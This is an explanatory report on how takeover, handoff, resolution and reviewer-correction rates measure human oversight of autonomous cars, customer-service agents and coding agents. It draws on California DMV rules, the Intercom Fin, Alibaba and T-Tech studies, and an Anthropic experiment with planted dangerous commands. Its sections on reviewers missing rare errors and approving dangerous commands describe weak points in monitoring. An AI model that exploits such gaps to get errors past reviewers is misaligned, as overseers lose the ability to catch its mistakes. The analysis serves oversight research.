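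A company can learn more from its takeovers by working out what would have happened without them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving and lists every actual contact between Waymo's cars and something else, along with the takeovers where a simulation predicted contact if the driver had not stepped in. This removes many precautionary takeovers from the count. But counting only the takeovers with a predicted contact is too lenient, as Safe Autonomy argues, because a car that would have missed a pedestrian by an inch has still made a mistake.

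A software team could try something similar by copying an interrupted session into a sandbox and letting the agent continue. If the copy finishes the task correctly, the interruption was probably a matter of preference or timing. This would only work if the sandbox can reproduce the files and services the agent was using.

### What California collects now

California has stopped requiring disengagement reports. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (February 2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They also left out simulations, private roads, driving in other states and all driving under deployment permits, which companies need before they can charge passengers. The reports therefore covered a smaller share of a company's driving as it moved from testing to paid service.

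California's new autonomous vehicle rules took effect on 28 April 2026. An earlier draft would have made disengagement reports monthly, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. The California DMV removed the reports after companies objected that many takeovers were discretionary or routine, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. That document describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's own definition covered only failures and safety, so companies could reasonably have disagreed about what to count.

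Since a 120-day transition ended in August, companies with test drivers have had to report takeovers monthly, but only those in which the driver was responding to a malfunction that stopped the system from driving reliably. They also report miles driven, hard braking and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it.

Under these rules, a company no longer looks worse because its drivers are cautious. But the company still has to decide whether each takeover was a response to a malfunction. If a driver steps in just before the car misjudges a gap in traffic, there may be no obvious malfunction to report. Hard braking leaves less room for judgement because the rule sets numerical thresholds. A company must report it when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least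 half a second, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. A car may brake that hard for a child or for a plastic bag, so companies must also report what kind of object triggered the braking.

Counts of stopped cars can also mislead because one cause can affect a whole fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Treating those stops as independent failures would greatly overstate how much anyone had learned about the cars' ordinary reliability.

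The rules also set minimum distances for a staged rollout. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makers of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without one, before applying for commercial deployment. They must also submit a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. At Waymo's 2019 rate, the first 50,000 miles would include about four takeovers. Even with no takeovers, the true rate could be as high as one every 16,700 miles, by the rule of three. The required mileage is therefore far too short to establish a low takeover rate with much precision, though it does guarantee some experience on the road.

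A car without a safety driver has nobody to take over, so regulators have to rely on events such as crashes and stopped cars. In November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). A coding agent that runs overnight with automatic approval also has nobody to interrupt it, so an interruption rate of zero is no evidence that its work is good.

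## What do handoff and resolution rates say about customer service agents?

A customer service agent often works with no employee watching, but the customer soon learns whether the problem has gone away. The customer can ask for a person, complain, contact the company again or give up. Companies turn these reactions into four measures:

- A handoff is the transfer of a customer's conversation from an AI agent to a human worker.
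- Containment means that no human worker joined the conversation.
- Deflection means that the customer never opened a contact with human staff.
- Resolution means that the customer's problem is over.

Suppose a customer asks when a refund will arrive. The agent answers "within three days", although the bank has rejected the refund. The customer leaves the chat, hears from the bank the next day, and phones the company.

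| Measure | When the customer leaves the chat | After the phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | None | None, because the call is a new contact |
| Containment | Contained | Still contained |
| Deflection | Deflected | Not deflected, if someone links the call to the chat |
| Resolution | Not resolved, though the software may assume it is | Depends on the person who answers the phone |

When an AI agent gives a customer a wrong answer and the customer leaves the chat without being transferred to a person, the company's handoff, containment and deflection rates improve that day. If the customer later calls about the same problem, the chat still counts as a success unless somebody connects it with the call.

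Companies that sell support software describe the same gaps. My AskAI's *Containment vs deflection vs resolution* quotes a formula for containment rate that divides the interactions completed entirely within the chatbot by all chatbot interactions. A customer who closes the window in anger raises that rate as much as a satisfied one. According to Fini's *Chatbot containment rate*, logs frequently record people as contained by default even when they left without an answer.

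### How Fin counts a resolution

Intercom publishes exact definitions of resolution for its customer service agent, Fin. *Reporting metrics & attributes* lists two kinds. In a confirmed resolution, the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer neither replies negatively nor asks for a person. Under Fin's pricing rules, 24 hours of silence after the last answer is enough, so the customer with the rejected refund would count as resolved.

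Assuming that silent customers got the help they needed can be badly wrong, although many satisfied customers do leave without a word, so ignoring silence would make Fin look worse than it is. One of Intercom's customers, bosbeest (2025), reviewed four weeks of conversations in a user forum post, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Fin had taken part in 40 conversations and marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16. That lowers the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently an arithmetic slip). People who post complaints probably have worse results than most, so this is not an estimate of Fin's usual accuracy.

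A polite reply is also weak evidence of a resolution. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a customer who wrote a few civil messages about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the agent for the help, then gave the lowest possible rating and called the experience "too convoluted". Under Fin's definition, a thank-you like that can count as confirmation.

Fin's deflection rate includes all the customers in its resolution rate, plus those who left before they got an answer. It also includes customers who reacted negatively to the last answer and then left, such as someone who types "That didn't answer my question" and closes the chat.

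Three further rates describe Fin's share of the work:

- involvement rate = conversations in which Fin was involved ÷ all conversations
- resolution rate = conversations Fin resolved ÷ conversations in which Fin was involved
- automation rate = involvement rate × resolution rate = conversations Fin resolved ÷ all conversations

### A higher rate for the same service

In the summer of 2026, Intercom stopped counting conversations as "involved" if Fin was active but never had the chance to answer, for instance because the company using Fin had told it to send that topic straight to a person. Intercom now calls these conversations "constrained".

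Fin's announcement gives an example with 1,000 conversations. Fin was active in 750, had the chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250.

| Rate | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | 750/1,000 = 75% | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution | 250/750 = 33% | 250/500 = 50% |
| Automation | 250/1,000 = 25% | 250/1,000 = 25% |

The resolution rate rises by 17 points although every customer got the same service. The new rate is arguably a better measure of Fin's answers, since Fin can't resolve a conversation it isn't allowed to answer. But Intercom moved its standard dashboards to the new definition and left existing custom reports on the old one, so a company can see two different resolution rates for the same month.

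The new rate also depends more on which conversations a company keeps away from Fin. Suppose 100 of the 500 conversations are payment disputes, and Fin resolves only 10 of them. If the company sends all disputes straight to its staff, Fin resolves 240 of the remaining 400. The resolution rate rises to 60%, while the automation rate falls to 24%. Under the old definition, the resolution rate would have fallen slightly, to 32%. Sending disputes to staff may well be good for those customers, but it doesn't improve Fin's answers.

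Customers who ask for a person before asking anything else also count as constrained. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 3,566 customers and found that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If customers Fin fails to help learn to ask for a person straight away, they are left out of the calculation and the resolution rate rises. The involvement rate would fall, so reading the two rates together helps.

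### Charging for resolutions

Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its agent Fin, whether confirmed or assumed. This gives the company a reason to make Fin better at solving problems, whereas charging per message would reward long conversations even if they solved nothing. But the incentive depends on how closely Intercom's definition of a resolution matches a solved problem.

| What happens | Charge |
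|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer, is frustrated and leaves silently | $0.99 |
| Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person | None |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | None |
| Fin completes a planned procedure that ends with a person | $0.99 |

Suppose 100 frustrated customers will leave silently unless Fin hands them over. If Fin detects the frustration in 80 of them, Intercom earns $19.80 from the other 20, but it earns $79.20 if Fin detects it in only 20. Better detection would therefore help the customers but reduce Intercom's revenue, at least in the short term. Nothing here suggests that Intercom acts on this incentive. Fin hands over frustrated customers by default, and Intercom advises companies to add rules that hand them over earlier.

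If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge. As written, the rule doesn't cover a phone call, so the company with the rejected refund would pay for the wrong answer and then pay an employee to correct it. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a company can also have Fin collect information before a handoff. If a customer asks for a person but doesn't reply when Fin asks for details, the conversation still counts as resolved and the company still pays.

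Until 12 March 2026, Intercom charged only for resolutions, so it earned nothing when its agent, Fin, gathered the details of a disputed payment and passed them to a specialist. It now also charges for planned handoffs, where Fin follows a procedure that the business using it designed to end with a person. This weakens Intercom's incentive to avoid handoffs, but only planned ones, because Intercom charges nothing when a general rule sends the same customer to the same specialist.

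### The Alibaba takeover experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that Alibaba ran in August 2024, a few months after its experiment with AI drafts. This time, an AI agent dealt directly with customers of Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. The company randomly assigned 647 workers to two groups. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised the agent on chats about standard problems and handled all other chats themselves, while the other 345 handled every chat without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 5.8% were suitable for the agent.

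A worker could take over from the agent at any time. Two algorithms also triggered takeovers, one when a request went beyond the agent's abilities and the other when a customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. After a takeover, the worker finished the chat.

In the chats suitable for the agent, average duration fell by about 15%, and customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points in the main analysis, an increase that could be due to chance. A second analysis, by hour instead of by day, found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on whether customers' problems got solved, but it is at least as plausible that the agent made resolution slightly worse.

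The chats that supervising workers handled alone also became about 2% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, possibly because workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly, so the overall average again did not show the fall in ratings on chats where the agent was working.

### Who triggered the takeover

Workers took over from the AI agent in 65% of the 11,069 chats that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail. The table compares these chats with similar ones that workers in the other group handled from start to finish.

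| How the takeover began | Share of agent chats | Duration | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm: customer frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

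(The paper gives somewhat different changes in duration, such as −64.6% in the last row, because it reads the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages.)

Alibaba randomised who supervised the agent, but not which chats led to a takeover. Wang and colleagues matched chats on factors including the type of problem, the worker's past performance and the tone of the customer's first message, but they couldn't match on what happened later. Every customer in the second row had become upset or doubtful, while many customers in the matched chats probably stayed calm. So part of the gap would exist even if workers handled these chats as well as anyone could.

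The last row is probably biased in the opposite direction, in the agent's favor, because it excludes every chat that an algorithm or a worker flagged as going wrong. Even so, customers rated the remaining chats 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person. They didn't come back more often, though, so the agent probably solved their problems about as well as a person would have. A containment rate would count all of these chats as successes.

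### Effort and timing

Workers seem to have tried less hard with upset customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after a takeover for frustration, compared with 10.0 after a technical takeover. An AI model that scored the transcripts rated the worker as proactive in 44% of takeovers for frustration and 58% of technical ones. In its ratings, workers also made less effort to gather information and offer solutions after takeovers for frustration, but showed about the same amount of empathy.

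Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, told the Tuck School of Business that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around. Pay may have contributed too. Alibaba multiplied workers' pay for ordinary chats by a quality bonus, but it seems to have paid for chats handed off by the agent by volume alone. If so, workers earned nothing extra for winning back an angry customer.

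Wang and colleagues also treat the workers' smaller share of the exchanges in chats with frustrated customers (43%, against 65% in technical takeovers) as a sign of low engagement. Much of that difference comes from how late the workers took over. They had just over five exchanges with the customer in both cases. Dividing the averages suggests that the agent had already had about seven exchanges with frustrated customers, but only about three before technical takeovers.

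When workers stepped in on their own initiative, they usually did so before much frustration had built up. Ratings still fell, but by much less than after the algorithm detected frustration, and repeat contacts did not increase. This fits the researchers' view that early intervention keeps a chat recoverable, but doesn't prove it, because workers may have chosen chats that were easier to save. Alibaba could test the idea by randomly varying the frustration algorithm's sensitivity.

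If the timing of handoffs matters, a company could lower its handoff rate while making its service worse. A less sensitive algorithm would trigger fewer handoffs, and the customers who did reach a person would be angrier by then.

A handoff's value also depends on what the person receiving it knows and how soon they can reply. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents of the bank Nubank and requires the full context to move with the customer. Otherwise the customer has to explain the problem again, and the handoff feels like a failure even if it prevented a mistake.

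Customers may avoid an agent because they expect a handoff. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, gave people a choice between queueing for a live worker and starting with a chatbot that might fail and send them to a queue. For example, if a chatbot takes two minutes and fails 40% of the time, and each failure adds ten minutes of queueing and live service, the average is 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 minutes. That is faster than going directly to a live worker if the direct route takes eight minutes. In choices like this, participants picked the chatbot less often than the average times would justify. One remedy the researchers propose is a shorter queue for people the chatbot has failed.

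### When a high handoff rate is good

An agent that recognises its limits should hand over often when the work is hard. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the company T-Tech. One model proposes the next step, such as sending a message or closing the chat. A second model estimates how likely a human operator is to accept it. If the estimate is below a set threshold, the operator takes control, and the agent later resumes from where the operator left off.

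The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator, including sessions in which the customer stopped replying. Operators stepped in during the other 55%, but their active time per customer still fell from 227 to 139 seconds, and blinded reviewers found no significant change in the correctness of the results. A company that demanded a lower handoff rate would have to let the agent act when it was less sure, which could lose the time savings or reduce correctness.

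Handing over more cases can also raise satisfaction, a trade-off that Gupta and colleagues describe at Nubank. Suppose that, out of 100 customers, 80 have easy problems and 20 have hard ones. The agent satisfies 90% of customers with easy problems and 40% of those with hard ones, while human staff satisfy 60% of the hard group. If the agent handles everyone, 72 + 8 = 80 customers are satisfied. If it hands the 20 hard cases to staff, 72 + 12 = 84 are satisfied. The agent's own satisfaction score rises from 80% to 90% because it no longer handles the hard cases, so a company should also track satisfaction across all customers, including those handed to staff.

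A high handoff rate is a worse sign when the staff who take over mostly give the same answer the agent would have given. They could check for this by comparing the agent's proposed answer with their own in a sample of handoffs.

### Customers who come back

A repeat contact is a delayed correction by the customer instead of a reviewer. It can expose a wrong answer in a chat that was counted as resolved. But a repeat contact isn't always the agent's fault. In the Alibaba data, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and human workers handled the great majority of those chats. An agent's repeat-contact rate therefore means little without a comparison group.

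*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised test at T-Tech. The test compared a new AI agent with an older scripted bot on questions about a referral programme, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

| Measure | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
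| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Stoianov and colleagues point out that a conversation can close without being resolved. If the agent had closed more conversations only because more customers gave up for the day, repeat contacts should have risen. They fell, which makes the higher closure rate more credible as a sign of resolution. But the agent's advantage in repeat contacts shrank from 5.2 points after two days to 2.9 after five, so it may have delayed some of them rather than prevented them.

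The time window should be long enough for a wrong answer to become apparent. In the researchers' example, an agent invents a deadline and promises a bonus "within eight days". A customer who believes this has no reason to complain until day nine, after a five-day window has closed. Fin's standard recontact rates cover 24, 48 and 72 hours and count any new conversation by the same customer after a resolution, even if it concerns a different problem.

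Reopened cases are easier to interpret because the customer returns to the original conversation, but the reopening rate also depends on the software's design. If a company hides old chats, the same dissatisfied customers will start new ones, and the rate will fall. Neither measure includes customers who give up for good or switch to another company.

Ratings can capture some of that dissatisfaction, but few people leave them. In Potteiger's sample of 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform, 5.55% had a rating, and only 9% of those ratings were 3 or lower. Potteiger had an AI model estimate satisfaction from the transcripts, which could in principle cover the unrated conversations too. When the model predicted a low rating, it was right about half the time, but it found only 31% of the conversations that customers had rated low.

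In the T-Tech test, the small drop in ratings was not statistically significant, and only about one conversation in ten was rated. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which system they were assessing, found a clearer difference, with at least one error in 25.9% of the scripted bot's conversations and 9.3% of the AI agent's. Reviewers kept checking after the launch and found errors, most of them probably minor, in 12% of 13,615 consultations. Over roughly the same weeks, the agent closed about 85% of conversations without a person, and its average rating stayed between 4.08 and 4.10.

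## Do reviewers keep catching errors when most of what they see is fine?

A reviewer of a customer service agent like T-Tech's reads a lot of good work between serious mistakes. The error model treated the detection rate d as fixed, but d can change with the agent's quality and the reviewer's experience. Researchers have described four effects that lower it.

| Effect | What happens to the reviewer | What makes it worse |
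|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Trusts the machine's answer more than it deserves | Seeing the answer first, when it is hard to check |
| Fatigue | Pays less attention as a session goes on | Long sessions without a break |
| Habituation | Approves automatically, without thinking | Many similar requests, nearly all harmless |
| Low-prevalence effect | Misses a larger share of errors when errors are rare | An agent that makes fewer mistakes |

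A break should help with fatigue, but a rested reviewer can still defer to the first draft they see. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the results of automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the machine didn't flag. A support worker who sends a draft with the wrong refund deadline makes an error of commission, and a programmer who misses a security hole because the automated scanner reported nothing makes an error of omission. The paper cites evidence that people rely on the machine less if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

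Reviewers may also lose skill over months or years. Writing about industrial automation in 1983, Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that doesn't measure how quickly people who review agents lose their skills.

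### Rare errors are easier to miss

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when a target was present in 50% of trials, and 30% when it was present in 1%. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

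Suppose people reviewed an agent in the same way, and its error rate fell from 50% to 1%. The detection rate would drop from 93% to 70%. Escaped errors would fall from 3.5 per 100 tasks to 0.3, so the agent would make 50 times fewer errors but only about 12 times fewer would escape. The better agent is still much safer in this example. Escaped errors increase only if the share that reviewers miss grows faster than the error rate shrinks:

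| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 10% | 5% |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 50% |
| Needless correction rate (f) | 2% | 1% |
| Correction rate (c) | 9.8% | 3.5% |
| Escaped errors per 100 tasks | 2 | 2.5 |

Here the agent makes half as many errors, but more of them reach customers. The correction rate falls by almost two thirds, so the update looks better than it is.

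Rarity alone probably wouldn't cause such a large drop in detection, since detection by Wolfe's participants fell only 23 points when targets became 50 times rarer. But people may also choose to check less. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research in which operators of highly reliable machines monitored them less as failures became less common. Some of this reduction is sensible, because checking takes time and finds fewer errors when the machine is reliable.

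Reviewers may also miss rare kinds of error more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent might edit the wrong file every day and try to delete a customer database once a year. Its reviewers could have a high average detection rate and still be likely to miss the deletion, because the average would mostly reflect the file edits.

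### A higher threshold or a wandering mind

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading explanation, which comes from signal detection theory. This theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell targets from non-targets and how much evidence they want before reporting a target. When targets are rare, people mainly seem to want more evidence, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

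This would lower both d and f. The alert reviewers in the error model had d = 80% and f = 2%. In the standard bell-curve version of the theory, equally able reviewers who required enough evidence to bring f down to 0.5% would catch only about 63% of errors. Their corrections would be more accurate, so they would seem more careful to anyone who looked only at their corrections.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two groups.

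The two explanations suggest different remedies. If reviewers want too much evidence before flagging an error, reminding them that errors do occur may help. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, made people more willing to report targets afterwards. Planting known errors in a review queue could work similarly. If reviewers' minds wander, shorter sessions may help more.

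It isn't clear how well these results apply to agent review. Looking for a T is much simpler than checking a contract, and the effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues note that in one experiment on spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only when people learned whether each answer was right. Reviewers of agents often don't learn that for weeks, if ever. But Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and their participants still missed more of the rare targets.

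Without feedback, people sometimes widen their idea of what counts as a target as targets become rarer. A reviewer who no longer finds real mistakes might start to correct matters of taste. Suppose an agent's error rate drops from 10% to 3% and reviewers still correct 80% of errors (d), but the share of correct outputs they change (f) rises from 2% to 5%. The correction rate falls only from 9.8% to 7.3%, which hides most of the improvement.

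### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran an experiment to directly test whether people catch dangerous commands, and published it in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

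Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue, habituation and rarity could all have contributed to that decline, because by the fiftieth prompt a tester has worked for longer, clicked "approve" more often and seen a longer run of safe commands. Differences between testers may also have contributed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it appeared after a fixed time, the fastest clickers would have seen the most prompts by then, and they might have missed it at any point.

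The testers also had no personal stake, since they weren't working on their own code and a destructive command matters less in an environment built for a study. Programmers with access to a live customer database may be more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so the study could understate or overstate how careful reviewers are in practice.

Anthropic also had a stake in the result. Its automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the company used this comparison to argue that its product, auto mode, is safer than human approval. But it didn't publish how often the classifier blocked commands needlessly in the experiment, and the detection rate means little without that figure.

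The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 that got past the classifier. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so human approval would have added very little as a second check.

Evidence from real work points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, an AI model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The safety system may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower the percentage there even if both modes caused the same amount of harm.

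If users catch about 13.6% of dangerous commands in ordinary use, the 3% rejection rate for permission prompts barely depends on how many commands are dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Users would reject about 30 of every 1,000 prompts, but they would stop a dangerous command only about once in every 7,000 prompts. If dangerous commands became ten times as common, the rejection rate would rise from 3% to about 3.1%.

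### Checking without finding the fault

People also miss errors that aren't rare. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it failed the automated checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it passed the checks but contained a hidden fault. Although the code was wrong in four of the six tasks, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%).

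In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers went beyond the required checks, for instance by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its code. But in only 35 cases did they produce evidence that could reveal the fault. One billing function, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. Software that counted test runs would have recorded the reviewer as active after either test.

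When participants missed a hidden fault, they still rated their confidence in their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a company can't learn much by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Time spent was a better clue. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

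A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because the second group had only six people and the tasks varied in difficulty. If the effect is real, a better agent could also lower the detection rate by failing visibly less often, which would give reviewers fewer reminders to look closely.

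### Do reviewers on GitHub become less careful?

These experiments lasted at most one session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for changes over months in *Habituation at the Gate*, using the AIDev collection of agents' pull requests. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. They then ordered the reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into ten groups.

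| Per review | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. Comments on specific lines (inline comments) fell by 22%. Approvals rose less when comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

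Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, workload and habituation.

Reviewers may have approved more because the code got better. Companies updated the agents during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They point out that pull requests didn't get smaller, and that approvals rose with a reviewer's own experience rather than with the date. But a pull request of the same size can contain better code. Each reviewer also gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate when the typical reviewer has only 17 reviews. Experienced reviewers might also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would make their approvals more justified.

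Reviewers' workload probably increased, since the median time from the opening of a request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. But workload alone is a poor explanation for the rise in approvals of agents' code, because overloaded reviewers would probably approve people's code more readily too. In the same projects, approvals of agents' requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approvals of people's requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Developers may have given more of the easy tasks to agents and kept the hard ones, which would fit both trends even if the reviewers hadn't changed.

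Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would have kept inspecting the code just as thoroughly. However, the number of comments depends on how many faults the code has as well as how closely reviewers look, so someone who reads good code carefully may have nothing to write. A fall in comments is therefore as ambiguous as a fall in the correction rate.

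A follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakens the case for habituation. It analysed the text of 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. Comments averaged about 17.5 words in both the first and last tenths, and didn't become less specific or less likely to suggest an action. People who had stopped paying attention would probably have written shorter and vaguer comments. But the reviewers could have skimmed most requests and commented carefully on a few.

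Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend in another collection of public GitHub projects. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% toward 14%, the usual share for people's pull requests. Projects that had merged agents' work without review seem to have started treating it more like people's work.

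Both trends could be real, because one is about whether anyone reviews a request and the other is about what reviewers decide. For example, if the share of requests with a human review rose from 50% to 86% while the detection rate in each review fell from 40% to 30%, the share of all errors that people catch would still rise from 20% to 26%. The studies also cover mostly different periods, since the AIDev reviews end in July 2025, around when the other trend begins.

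For 40.1% of agents' requests in the data from Agarwal and colleagues, the only person who examined the request was the developer who had called on the agent. Agents' requests appear to get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. Neither study measured how many errors reviewers missed, so neither shows whether review got better or worse.

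### Planted errors in drafts to patients

Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory did measure missed errors, in a simulation with 20 primary care doctors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each doctor reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts that answered fictitious patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

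- a typo in the name of a medication;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in a child whose symptoms the draft put down to a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the 20 doctors, so at least 52 of the 80 replies to these messages went out with the mistake still in them. Only one doctor corrected all four.

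For each error, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in, since at least 13 missed it and only seven to nine sent the draft unedited. A system that counted any edit as a correction would have recorded a correction for 55–65% of the faulty drafts, although doctors fixed the error in at most 35%.

Even so, 90% of the doctors said in a survey afterwards that they trusted the tool's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. That is plausible, but they would need a comparison group with more errors to test it. Doctors who wrote their own replies might also have overlooked the blood clot, though they wouldn't have started from a draft containing the typo. Errors also weren't especially rare, since 22% of the drafts had faults. If a hospital's real drafts have far fewer,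 doctors could miss an even larger share of them because of the low-prevalence effect, although they might also be more careful with real patients.

Medical reviewers do sometimes catch most errors. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors in those notes were common, and a misheard word often looks wrong on the page. The paper also warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is absent. A reply to a patient with a possible blood clot can read well even if it leaves out the advice to go to hospital.

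### Alerts that clinicians override

A high correction rate can also come from inattention. Young noted that clinicians override about 90% of decision-support alerts. A common explanation is that many alerts are irrelevant, such as a warning about two drugs that the patient has taken together safely for years. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. They may then ignore the useful warnings too.

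Suppose the software shows 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are irrelevant and 100 matter. One clinician reads them all and judges each one correctly. Another dismisses 90% of them without reading them.

| | Careful clinician | Inattentive clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of irrelevant alerts | 900 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Overrides of important alerts | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |

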